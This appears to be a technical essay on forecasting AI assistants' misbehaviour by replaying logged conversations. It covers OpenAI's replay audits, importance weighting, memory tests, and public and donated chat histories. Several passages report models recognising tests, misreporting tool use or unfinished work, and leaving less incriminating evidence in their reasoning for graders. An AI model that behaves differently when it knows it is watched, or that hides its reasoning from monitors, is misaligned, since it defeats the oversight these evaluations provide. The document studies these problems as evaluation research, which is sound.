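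The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new, as predicted, but many failures could still occur. A behaviour just below the threshold could occur about 74,000 times daily if users sent 2.6 billion messages a day, the figure for ChatGPT in the 2025 study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. The calculation also depends on the audit recognising every behaviour that reaches ten cases, which the researchers assumed but did not measure.

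The threshold applies to a check made after release, on 700,000 real conversations. With 200,000 simulated replies before release, the same rule would give a threshold of 1 in 10,000. For behaviours that the grader can already detect, OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 would contain one case on average, and more than a third of samples would contain none.

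These limits matter for accumulated state because dangerous states can be rare. Suppose one turn in 10,000 comes from a user whose history has put the model in a harmful state, and the model fails on 10% of those turns. Such failures then occur on 1 in 100,000 turns overall. A random sample of 700,000 turns would contain seven of them on average, and about five times out of six it would contain fewer than the ten the audit needs. A larger sample would help, as would oversampling the relevant histories and correcting for the oversampling.

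### Does the model notice that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Replay should make a test harder to recognise, since the model sees a real person's conversation. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real use or a test, searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and searched for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

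| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The traditional tests included coding and mathematics problems and scenarios designed to tempt the model into scheming. The model seems to have recognised most of them as tests from obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were often from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

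These results come from GPT-5.2 answering prefixes from its own conversations. In a forecast, the candidate model must continue a conversation that another model began, and could notice the change in style. The table therefore shows how natural a replayed conversation looks under favourable conditions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later, less reassuring result. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using a language model to imitate the tools. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and 0.76% in the original traffic.

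Astra may have noticed something artificial about the simulation, or it may mention tests more often than the mixture of models that produced the original traffic. Knowing how often it mentions them in real work would help to separate these explanations. OpenAI points out that metagaming was almost equally common in real and simulated traffic. On tasks where neither model showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison can't exclude unstated awareness.

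### Replay in later system cards

OpenAI now regularly includes replay in its safety reports, but the figures are hard to compare between reports. The March card's forecasts imply that 46.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies would violate the harassment policy. The June study's revised forecast was 36.5 and the real rate was 63.4, so the improved software's harassment forecast was less accurate than the March one.

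In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) used GPT-5.4 conversations to forecast a harassment rate of 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and acknowledged that some estimates had significant biases. In July, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast a rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The July card found no significant difference in harassment between simulations of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the sixfold drop must come from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment.

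The July card also skipped the last of the five steps. OpenAI had changed its software so much since April that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened after release. It said it would prioritise making such comparisons possible for future cards. A company could do this by keeping the old software and grading instructions until it has checked the forecasts that depend on them.

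In place of that check, OpenAI measured the environment error by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misconduct, and several of the misconduct errors were too large to be explained by chance. From simulations of both models, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more forbidden sexual content and about 40% fewer harmful replies on mental health than GPT-5.5. It tested many categories at a lenient significance level of 0.1 without adjusting for the number of tests, so one or two of the reported changes could be false positives.

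For the misconduct categories, the grader uses the model's written reasoning to tell a deliberate falsehood from an honest mistake. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If that trend continues, forecast rates of misconduct could fall because the grader has less evidence, even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

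All these forecasts concern OpenAI's models, and OpenAI held the logs, wrote the grading instructions and checked the results. Public conversations gave weaker forecasts in the study by Williams and colleagues, who encourage other AI companies to measure how well such conversations predict the behaviour of models not made by OpenAI. The results would help to show whether replay works beyond ChatGPT.

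### How much accumulated state does replay test?

Replay starts the candidate model from a state built up through earlier use. A prefix can contain many earlier turns, and the final request comes from the same person as the history, so replay keeps realistic combinations of request and state. For an assistant that carries nothing over between conversations, the prefix contains nearly all of the user's accumulated state.

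The candidate model writes only one reply, however. In terms of the two rules from the start, replay applies the reply rule once and never applies the update rule to the result:

In replay: the candidate draws y_t from p(y | x_t, s_t), where the old model's replies helped to produce s_t

After release: the candidate's own replies help to produce s_t, and y_t becomes part of s_(t+1)

A small tendency can therefore have effects that build up after release but don't appear in the test. Suppose each reply has a 1% chance of leaving a false note in the model's memory of the user. A grader that looks for false notes would find them in 1% of the simulated replies. After 100 replies, 63% of users would have at least one. Replay would miss any bad advice based on those notes, because it generates only a single reply and the advice would come later.

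Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures and don't say how many turns they tried. The result is plausible for similar models and for behaviours that mostly depend on the latest request, but the environment errors were large enough to hide a modest improvement. Results from a few extra turns would also be weak evidence about months of use. OpenAI still describes longer simulations as a possible way to make the method more realistic.

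The study also leaves out part of the state. The researchers excluded conversations with attached files, such as long contracts or medical results, because their software could not process the files. Temporary Chats are missing too, and the paper does not say whether the researchers restored ChatGPT's saved memories as they stood at the time, used a later version or left them out.

The environment check offers some indirect evidence on this point. If the simulation lacked memories that the live product had, and this affected the overall misbehaviour rate, the same model's simulated and real results would differ. The median difference of 1.2 for forbidden content in the July card makes a large effect unlikely in the typical category. But the few users with extensive memories make up a small part of the average, so a large effect on them could go undetected.

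Removing personal information can also change the state. OpenAI suspects that its removal software caused the grader to report fabricated facts where there were none, and that this may have affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently. The problem could be worse in tests of memory, because names, places and personal circumstances are what an assistant is supposed to remember. If the software deletes a user's home town from the history, the grader can mark a correct reference to it as fabricated.

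Even the comparison with real use covers at most three weeks of GPT-5.4's own contributions to a user's state, because the conversations date from the second and third weeks after its release. Older material came from earlier models. Williams and colleagues also report results by type of misbehaviour, not by length of history, so a forecast could be accurate on average but wrong for long-standing users. A company could check this with little extra work by grading samples again three and six months after release and breaking down the results by how long each person has used the model.

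For models that change their weights during use, all of this evidence is indirect. Suppose a tester samples a turn from a user's two-hundredth conversation and runs only that conversation through a fresh copy of the model. The copy's weights would reflect only one conversation with the user. To reproduce the weights the model would actually have by then, the tester would first have to run the previous 199 conversations in order, with the same schedule of updates. This would take far more computation than replaying a prefix, which the model only has to read, and the logs would have to preserve the user's history from the beginning.

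## What changes when the logged replies came from another model?

A user's next message usually depends on the assistant's last reply, so a user in an older model's log might have written different messages after the first one if they had been talking to the candidate model. A history is on-policy if its replies came from the candidate, and off-policy if they came from another model. Replayed prefixes from an older model's log are off-policy, so they can put the candidate in states that its own users would rarely reach, and miss states that its users would reach often.

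### One dialogue, three ways to use it

Suppose a user tells the old model that their knee hurts after running and asks what to take. The old model asks whether they take any other medicines. The user says they take warfarin, a blood thinner, and the old model warns them not to combine it with ibuprofen because of the risk of bleeding. Later, the user asks what to take for a headache. Unlike the old model, the candidate model has the flaw of recommending ibuprofen without asking about other medicines.

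The tester wants to use the headache question as a probe, and can build the state for it in three ways.

| | Keep the old replies | Keep only the user's messages | Let a simulated user take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | The old model asks about other medicines | The candidate recommends ibuprofen | The candidate recommends ibuprofen |
| Next user message | Mentions warfarin | Mentions warfarin, though nobody asked | Asks how many tablets to take |
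| State before the probe | Warfarin and a warning about ibuprofen | Warfarin and the candidate's own ibuprofen advice | The candidate's own ibuprofen advice, no warfarin |
| Likely answer to the probe | Safe | Probably safe | Ibuprofen again |

Only the simulated user exposes the flaw here. If the tester keeps the old replies, the candidate benefits from a question it would never have asked. If the tester keeps the user's messages and regenerates the replies, the user still mentions warfarin, even though the candidate didn't ask the question that prompted it. But a simulated user that volunteers its whole medical history would hide the flaw too.

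Researchers met this problem with earlier systems for booking hotels and flights. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (2022) calls it a "policy mismatch", where a new reply can be correct and still take the conversation in a different direction from the logged reply. According to *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard scores for such systems nevertheless came from a "pseudo-dialogue" of logged user messages and new replies.

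If the candidate model changes its weights during use and its updates use whole conversations, keeping the old model's replies would also train the candidate on that model's writing and might make the two behave more alike. This is an extrapolation, since the direct evidence comes from models with fixed weights.

### The probability of a history

The three designs go wrong in different places, which is easier to see if we write the probability of a history as a product. Let h be a history of T turns and h_(t−1) the part before turn t. The user writes message x_t with probability u(x_t | h_(t−1)), and the old model gives reply y_t with probability q_old(y_t | x_t, s_t). Multiplying over all turns gives:

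P_old(h) = Π_t u(x_t | h_(t−1)) × q_old(y_t | x_t, s_t)

If the same people used the candidate model instead, the probability of the same history would be:

P_new(h) = Π_t u(x_t | h_(t−1)) × q_new(y_t | x_t, s′_t)

Here s′_t is the state the candidate would be in after the same earlier turns. Keeping the old replies leaves the user terms right but the model terms wrong. Regenerating the replies with the candidate corrects the model terms, but the user's messages were written in response to replies that are no longer in the history. Using a simulated user also keeps the model terms right, but replaces u with the simulator's probabilities.

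In principle, a tester can keep the logged histories intact and correct for the change of model by giving each one an importance weight:

w(h) = P_new(h) / P_old(h) = Π_t [ q_new(y_t | x_t, s′_t) / q_old(y_t | x_t, s_t) ]

The user terms cancel, so the tester doesn't need to know how people respond. Suppose the old model asks about other medicines in 80% of conversations about painkillers and the candidate would ask in 40%. Each logged conversation with the question gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each one without it gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. Out of 1,000 logged conversations, the 800 with the question then count as 400 and the other 200 count as 600, which matches the candidate's 40% rate. Those 200 also show how real people reacted when the assistant didn't ask.

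The correction fails if the candidate gives replies that the old model never gave, because no logged history contains them. It also requires both models' probabilities for every logged reply. For a model that changes its weights, the tester would have to run all the updates along each history to calculate s′_t.

### Why the weights fail for long histories

Even when the correction is valid, the weights become extremely uneven as histories get longer. The average weight is always 1, so the mean squared weight measures how uneven they are. The effective sample size of n weighted histories is roughly n divided by the mean squared weight. If the mean squared ratio is 1.1 at every turn, whatever happened before, the mean squared weight is 1.1^T after T turns.

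| Turns | Mean squared weight | What 1 million logged histories are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 909,000 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 386,000 |
| 50 | 117 | 8,500 |
| 100 | 13,800 | 73 |

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) names this problem the "curse of horizon" in reinforcement learning, where researchers often want to evaluate one decision rule with data from another. A mean squared ratio of 1.1 per turn is optimistic for language models, because each reply is a long series of choices. If the ratio's mean square were 1.01 per token, it would be 7.3 for a 200-token reply and more than 400 million over ten such replies.

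One common remedy is to weight each outcome only by the choices that came before it. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that this doesn't always make estimates less variable. It can't help with a probe at the end of a history, because every reply in the history came before the probe. Another remedy avoids the long product by comparing how often the two models reach the same state. That works when states recur, but two long conversations are almost never identical, so the tester would first have to decide which states count as the same.

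A tester can also ignore the histories with the largest weights and calculate how much they could have contributed to the failure rate. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2013) used this method, called clipping, on advertising data from Bing. For long conversations, it would leave a very wide range of possible failure rates. Suppose the weights in the 100-turn example follow a log-normal distribution and the tester drops every history with a weight above 100. The dropped histories would make up about 52% of the candidate's real use. If the rest contributed one percentage point to the failure rate, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 53%.

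### Why logs work better for adverts and news

Weighting worked for Bottou and colleagues because they changed very little at a time. For each page of search results, they randomly scaled the score an advert needed to appear in the most prominent position. They recorded 22 million pages over five weeks and used them to estimate what would have happened with other scaling factors. Each weight depended on one random number for one page, so they never had to multiply weights over a hundred turns. They also assumed that users and advertisers would not react to the change over time, and advised measuring satisfaction separately to check that assumption.

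According to their paper, plain replay without weights requires the tester to know every step between the changed part and the measurement. An image classifier meets this condition because its answer doesn't affect the next image. A conversation meets it for one reply, which the tester can generate and grade. A conversation no longer meets it when the measurement comes after another user message, because nobody knows exactly how the user would have responded to the new reply.

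Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, avoided the unknown user response in another way. Yahoo's front page had shown some visitors an article picked at random from about 20. To test a new recommendation algorithm, the researchers kept only the visits in which it would have picked the article the visitor saw. They discarded about 19 visits in 20, but every remaining click was a real response to the new algorithm's choice. On each of the ten days they compared, the estimated click rates were very close to those in live use.

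The same approach won't work for conversations, because two models will almost never write exactly the same reply. Even with only 20 possible replies, ten matches in a row would occur about once in ten trillion histories. The Yahoo method also treats visits as independent, but the researchers found that in live use they probably weren't. People repeatedly saw the same winning article and were presumably less likely to click each time, while visitors in the random logs saw a mixture of articles. The researchers therefore counted consecutive views of the same article as one visit. This simple fix has no obvious equivalent for a user who has spent months with an assistant.

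### How much do borrowed replies matter?

If testers can't correct for the old replies, they need to know how much harm those replies do. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of nine models. One model wrote the earlier replies and another wrote only the last one. They then compared the second model's score with its score when it had written every reply itself. They used 200 conversations each from the benchmarks CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, and Multi-IF, which adds new instructions about format and wording over three turns.

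Of 72 pairings of different models, 16 had a statistically significant effect on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF, when chance would produce about four on each. The largest effects were on Multi-IF, where GPT-5 nano's success rate rose by 13 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell by nearly 8 points when GPT-5 nano had written them. Some of the change in these scores reflects how well the earlier model followed the instructions it was given, which also counts towards the score.

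These are tests of ability, but the same thing could happen with safety. A careful old model can leave warnings and refusals in the log that a careless candidate then imitates, so replay would underestimate the candidate's failure rate. Replies from a careless old model could make replay overestimate it.

An effect can also be small on average but large in particular conversations. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, gave five models tasks whose details emerged over several turns. They then replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

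The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. Most replacements made no difference, but in 64% of the conversations at least one of them improved the result. The researchers tried about six replacements per conversation, so some improvements could be luck. In a check with one of the models, Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply helped more than rerunning the conversation. The old model's replies may therefore decide the result in only a few histories, and a tester who compares averages would barely see the effect.

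### Memory systems tested on GPT-4.1's conversations

All of these experiments used short conversations. Cheng and colleagues made the comparison over longer histories, using AMEMGYM's simulated users. Each assistant first talked to the 20 users itself, over about 47 sessions per user. The researchers then gave each assistant the conversations that GPT-4.1 had held with the same users, let it update its memory from those, and asked the same 200 questions.

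The scores below run from 0, for random guessing, to 1, for perfect memory. All ten memory systems used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini. Seven write notes and look them up later. The three numbers after "notes" are how many messages pass between memory updates, how many recent messages stay in the context, and how many notes the system retrieves for each question.

| Memory system | Own conversations | GPT-4.1's conversations | Change in rank |
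|---|---|---|---|
| Notes (2, 4, 30) | 0.291 | 0.253 | down 3 |
| Notes (2, 8, 30) | 0.278 | 0.271 | none |
| Notes (2, 4, 10) | 0.275 | 0.273 | up 2 |
| Notes (4, 4, 30) | 0.262 | 0.229 | down 3 |
| Notes (2, 0, 30) | 0.261 | 0.262 | up 2 |
| Notes (2, 4, 50) | 0.251 | 0.248 | up 1 |
| Notes (8, 4, 30) | 0.233 | 0.221 | down 1 |
| Search over the raw text | 0.227 | 0.241 | up 2 |
| Whole conversation in context | 0.203 | 0.198 | down 1 |
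| Notes kept in context | 0.172 | 0.199 | up 1 |

Nine of the ten systems changed rank, and the best one fell to fourth. A developer who relied on GPT-4.1's conversations would have concluded that retrieving 10 notes works better than retrieving 30, when the reverse was true. Keeping four recent messages in the context went from the best of three settings to the worst. But more frequent memory updates were better in both tests.

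The researchers also compared eight language models without a separate memory system. Six kept their places.

| Language model | Own conversations | GPT-4.1's conversations | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.336 | 0.339 | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.327 | 0.317 | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.269 | 0.204 | down 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.244 | 0.214 | none |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.244 | 0.244 | up 2 |
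| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.203 | 0.198 | none |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.152 | 0.165 | none |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.149 | 0.164 | none |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that memory systems are more sensitive because what they store depends closely on how they talk to the user, whereas language models converse in fairly similar ways. Their scores only partly support this. The average change was 0.014 for the memory systems and 0.018 for the language models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score changed the most. The memory systems changed rank more often largely because their scores were closer together to begin with. Some of the gaps are tiny, and with only 20 users, a few of the reversals could be noise.

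The experiment may also understate the problem. The simulated user opened each session with a prepared message that was the same for every assistant. Those messages contained the facts the assistant would later need, so both sets of conversations included much the same information about the user. But in the warfarin example, the important fact appears only if the assistant asks for it.

### Why OpenAI's prefix errors look smaller

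OpenAI's results seem to point the other way, since Williams and colleagues traced their largest forecast errors mainly to the simulated environment. Part of the contrast is scale. Even with a perfect environment, an error factor of about 2.5 would have remained, which could easily matter to a company deciding whether to release a model, while Flash-Lite's score in AMEMGYM fell by only about a quarter.

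OpenAI's typical prefix error is also likely to be modest, because the candidate wrote only one reply per prefix. In AMEMGYM, each system updated its memory over dozens of sessions, so an early difference in what it stored could affect everything that followed.

The models OpenAI compared, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, were also closely related. In Khraishi and colleagues' experiment, swapping one GPT-5 model for another changed CoQA scores by at most 1.3 points, and none of those changes was statistically significant. On Multi-IF, however, earlier replies from GPT-5.2 raised GPT-5 nano's success rate by nearly 11 points, even though the two models belong to the same family. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are much closer in ability than GPT-5.2 and nano, so a company that replaces a small model with a large one should expect larger prefix errors than OpenAI found.

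Many messages in ordinary chats hardly depend on the earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) studied public logs of real conversations and found that 36% of messages after the first could be answered without any of the history. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often left the quality of the next answer unchanged. If ChatGPT's traffic is similar, a large share of the replies that OpenAI graded would have been much the same whichever model had written the earlier ones.

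The remaining messages are the concern when testing accumulated state. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user had received code for one method of plotting data and asked for another method instead. With the old code in its context, the model introduced a bug by carrying over a setting that didn't belong in the new version. It got the answer right when the old code was left out. OpenAI could find out how common such cases are by reporting its prefix errors separately for short and long conversations.

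### Regenerating the replies

Since old replies can distort a test, one option is to keep only the user's messages and let the candidate write the replies. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) compared this design with other designs, using four systems that answer questions about a passage the user can't see. In the usual test, the history contained correct answers written by people. In another version, each system's own answers formed the history. The study also collected 1,446 new conversations in which people questioned the systems live.

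| System | Correct answers in the history (F1) | Own answers in the history (F1) | Live users (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 87.9% |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 87.8% |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 81.0% |
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 82.6% |

F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, so only the ranking of the systems can be compared with the accuracy figures. The usual test ranked GraphFlow above BERT, but the order was reversed with live users. Giving each system its own answers produced the same ranking as live users, which is encouraging, but four systems are too few to prove much.

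However, the regenerated conversations were often incoherent. In 100 conversations with the best system, 23% of the recorded questions no longer made sense or had a different correct answer. In one, the system failed to name a band's first song, and the next recorded question was "How did it fare?" Software that tried to repair such questions by inserting the missing names detected 72% of the broken ones, but its repairs changed no system's overall score by more than 1.4 points. These conversations had about seven questions each. Over months of messages, far more of the user's side could stop making sense.

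Developers of self-driving cars have tested both this design and its main alternative on a large scale. nuPlan, a driving benchmark, can replay recorded traffic around a new planner, the software that chooses the car's route. The other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does, like a user whose messages are fixed. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, warns that the simulation "quickly diverges" once the planner departs from the log. nuPlan therefore also offers cars that react by following simple rules called the Intelligent Driver Model.

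Switching from recorded to reactive traffic affects some planners much more than others. In *CaRL* (2025), Diffusion Planner's score fell from 90 out of 100 to 83, while the paper's own planner scored about 91 with both. The score for the human driver's original route also fell, from 93.5 to 80.3, because the route was a response to the real traffic and no longer fitted once the other cars behaved differently. A drop like Diffusion Planner's therefore doesn't prove that recorded traffic had inflated its score.

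*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the simple rules controlling simulated traffic with a model that had learned to drive more like people. On one set of scenarios, the human route's score rose from 76 to 94 and Diffusion Planner's from 83 to 88, while a basic rule-based planner's fell from 72 to 71. Unrealistic traffic had therefore caused much of the apparent weakness of the human route and Diffusion Planner. A simulated user who reacts unrealistically to a candidate assistant could distort its test in the same way.

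## Can outsiders test without a company's private logs?

Only OpenAI could have made the replay forecasts described earlier, because only OpenAI holds ChatGPT's logs. Academics, governments and rival companies need another source of conversations, such as WildChat, a public collection of about a million. OpenAI has checked how well WildChat predicts misbehaviour on ChatGPT.

### Where WildChat's conversations came from

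For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in return for permission to publish the conversations. Visitors didn't need an account. They agreed to the collection, use and sharing of their data, then confirmed in a second window that the researchers could publish it. People at 204,736 IP addresses used the service between April 2023 and May 2024.

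Their conversations averaged 2.5 turns. About 59% had only one turn, and 3.7% had more than ten. The visitors were also unusual. Zhao and colleagues expect that many worked in IT, and suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid under their own names. Between them, two automated filters flagged 10% of user messages as toxic. Hicke and Tomlinson compared a later and larger release, WildChat-4.8M, with Bing Copilot and found that WildChat users' tasks most resembled those of Copilot's heaviest users.

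### How accurate are forecasts from public conversations?

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those on ChatGPT. The WildChat forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. If a behaviour occurred 30 times per 100,000 replies, an average error would put the WildChat forecast at about 12 or 73, and the private one at about 17 or 53. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to choose between two similar models.

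Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report larger errors in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a blog post released alongside the paper. They say some figures differ because the post covers more models.

| | Paper | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Average error for misconduct, grader sees the reasoning | 2.5 | 3.6 |
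| Average error for misconduct, grader doesn't see it | 3.1 | 4.0 |

If each average gives every model equal weight and nothing else changed, the errors for o3 and GPT-5 must have averaged about 5.3. The paper's figures may therefore be too optimistic for other models. Across all five models and 19 categories, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate.

The last two rows of the table matter to outsiders, who usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader made the average forecast only somewhat worse, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents doubtful information as certain, understandably so because the reply alone may give no sign of the model's doubts.

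Forecasts from WildChat were much less accurate for six kinds of misconduct that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, which use tools over many steps. These include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That seems inconsistent with an average of 3.6 for misconduct as a whole, because six of the eight misconduct categories belong to the agent group. They don't explain how they calculated the 37, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. The comparison also used ChatGPT, where agent tasks are much less common than in OpenAI's coding product, Codex, so forecasts for a product like Codex could be even worse.

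Old conversations can still reveal faults specific to a new model. When GPT-5.1 answered WildChat prompts, calculator hacking appeared at about the same rate as in real use, although the behaviour first arose more than a year after WildChat's data collection ended.

This validation shows how well public conversations can replace private ones when OpenAI generates the replies with its full safety software and grades them itself. An outside tester using the public developer interface may get different system prompts, tools and safeguards, and the largest errors in OpenAI's own forecasts came from differences of that kind. The tester would also need access to the candidate model before its release.

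### The agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They collected the models' replies to 10,000 prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned behaviour, without giving it a list of categories. They compared the resulting ranking with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misconduct such as deception or undermining human oversight. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.973.

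They offer two explanations for the agreement between WildChat's ranking and Petri's overall scores. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or agreeing to requests too readily. In that case, both methods measure ordinary quality, and their agreement provides little evidence about rare, serious failures. Comparing WildChat's ranking with Petri's results on only the most serious scenarios would help distinguish between these explanations.

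Part of the agreement could also arise because both sets of scores changed in a similar way from older to newer models. The grader, an OpenAI model, may also favour other OpenAI models. Repeating the grading with o3 produced almost the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### Why WildChat can't supply long histories

All of these results concern single replies after short conversations. About 67% of the conversations in OpenAI's sample had no more than two user messages. Testing long-term state requires many conversations from the same person, in order, and very few people in WildChat have such a history. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 95% of the users in WildChat-4.8M had only one conversation. Just 837 of 2.6 million had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days.

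The researchers compared 300 of those 837 with 300 people who had donated their full ChatGPT histories:

| Average | All WildChat users | 300 long-term WildChat users | 300 ChatGPT donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations per person | 1.8 | 418 | 461 |
| Turns per conversation | 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Days of activity | 2.2 | 333 | 714 |

Even the 837 may not each be one person. WildChat doesn't directly link a person's conversations, so researchers treat each scrambled internet address as one user. A family sharing a connection then counts as one user, and someone who uses a phone and a laptop may count as two. A tester who built a memory from the family's shared history could combine one person's allergies with another's medicines.

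Hicke and Tomlinson tried to remove shared connections by excluding addresses with more than 161 conversations or more than three countries, states or languages. This removed 677,000 conversations, but the conversation limit also excludes any real person who used the service heavily. They found that some of the remaining traffic came from software sending the same template repeatedly, which would create a long history unlike any real user's.

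### Donated histories

Researchers don't have to link donated conversations themselves, because a person can export everything from one account. Karnam and colleagues used the right of access in European data protection law to collect 138,231 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. They paid donors $5 and accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over 90 days. About 61% of the donors were men. Half of the donors lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, France or Spain.

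Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. After they excluded the people with the fewest messages, the median donor had 75 conversations and 77% of donors were under 35. For *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers recruited only people who had discussed health with a chatbot. They asked for at least six months of history with Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT and received a median of 364 sessions per person. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) covers the full accounts of 36 undergraduates at one American university.

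These collections contain real long-term use, but the donors are not a random sample of users. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 participants (27%) completed the study and donated their ChatGPT history. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 donors tended to have used companion chatbots for longer than people who kept their logs private, and single people were more likely to donate. A tester can correct for such differences only if the researchers recorded them.

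Most donated histories are also unavailable to other testers. Karnam and colleagues do not share the histories they collected and will delete them within three years of finishing the project.

*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) publishes ten people's conversations with an AI companion, a rare public release of linked histories. It has 27,218 messages and covers up to 120 days per person. Two people account for 73% of the messages, so a failure found after thousands of messages could reflect one person's habits.

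In their random sample of 1,169 messages, only 40 (3.4%) depended on anything outside the current exchange, so a tester who replays random messages would see few cases where the model has to remember something. The other messages are still worth testing, because an old state can affect a reply that doesn't need it. When the researchers labelled earlier messages as "memories", models brought up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often, even when it was irrelevant.

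### Removing names without breaking the memory

Researchers usually remove personal details before sharing a history, which can destroy the connections a memory depends on. Suppose a user mentions in March that Anna can't eat nuts and Ben can't eat fish, and in June asks what to cook for Anna. If software has replaced every name with "person", the model can no longer tell which food to avoid. The collection Zaman and Hoque used has generic labels like this instead of names and places.

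Using the same false name for a person in every session solves this problem. If Anna always becomes Clara, her sessions in March and June can still be connected. *CAMP* (2026), which presents a privacy tool for long conversations, reports that substitution doesn't make a conversation less useful as long as each false name stays the same throughout. Behnam and colleagues rewrote every message in full, also with consistent substitutes. Rewriting protects people better, but it also changes users' wording, which a model may adapt to over months of use.

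Consistent histories are also easier to trace back to a person, because small details accumulate. In 2006, AOL released about 20 million searches from 650,000 users under false identifiers, and journalists identified one woman from her searches. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave 40 of those histories to an AI agent with web access. In ten cases, the agent named a person and the researchers could confirm the match from public evidence. They had chosen histories with many references to places, jobs and interests, so this 25% rate can't be generalized to all AOL users. But testing accumulated state requires long chat histories, which are likely to contain many such details.

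Sharing only the saved state wouldn't remove the risk. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from a group of 80 ChatGPT users who had donated their data. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without an explicit request from the user, and 28% contained personal data as European law defines it. Zaman and Hoque classified 41% of 7,051 entries as health information, but most of these were facts such as age or occupation that people had given as background to a health question. Only 3.6% of all entries carried a high privacy risk.

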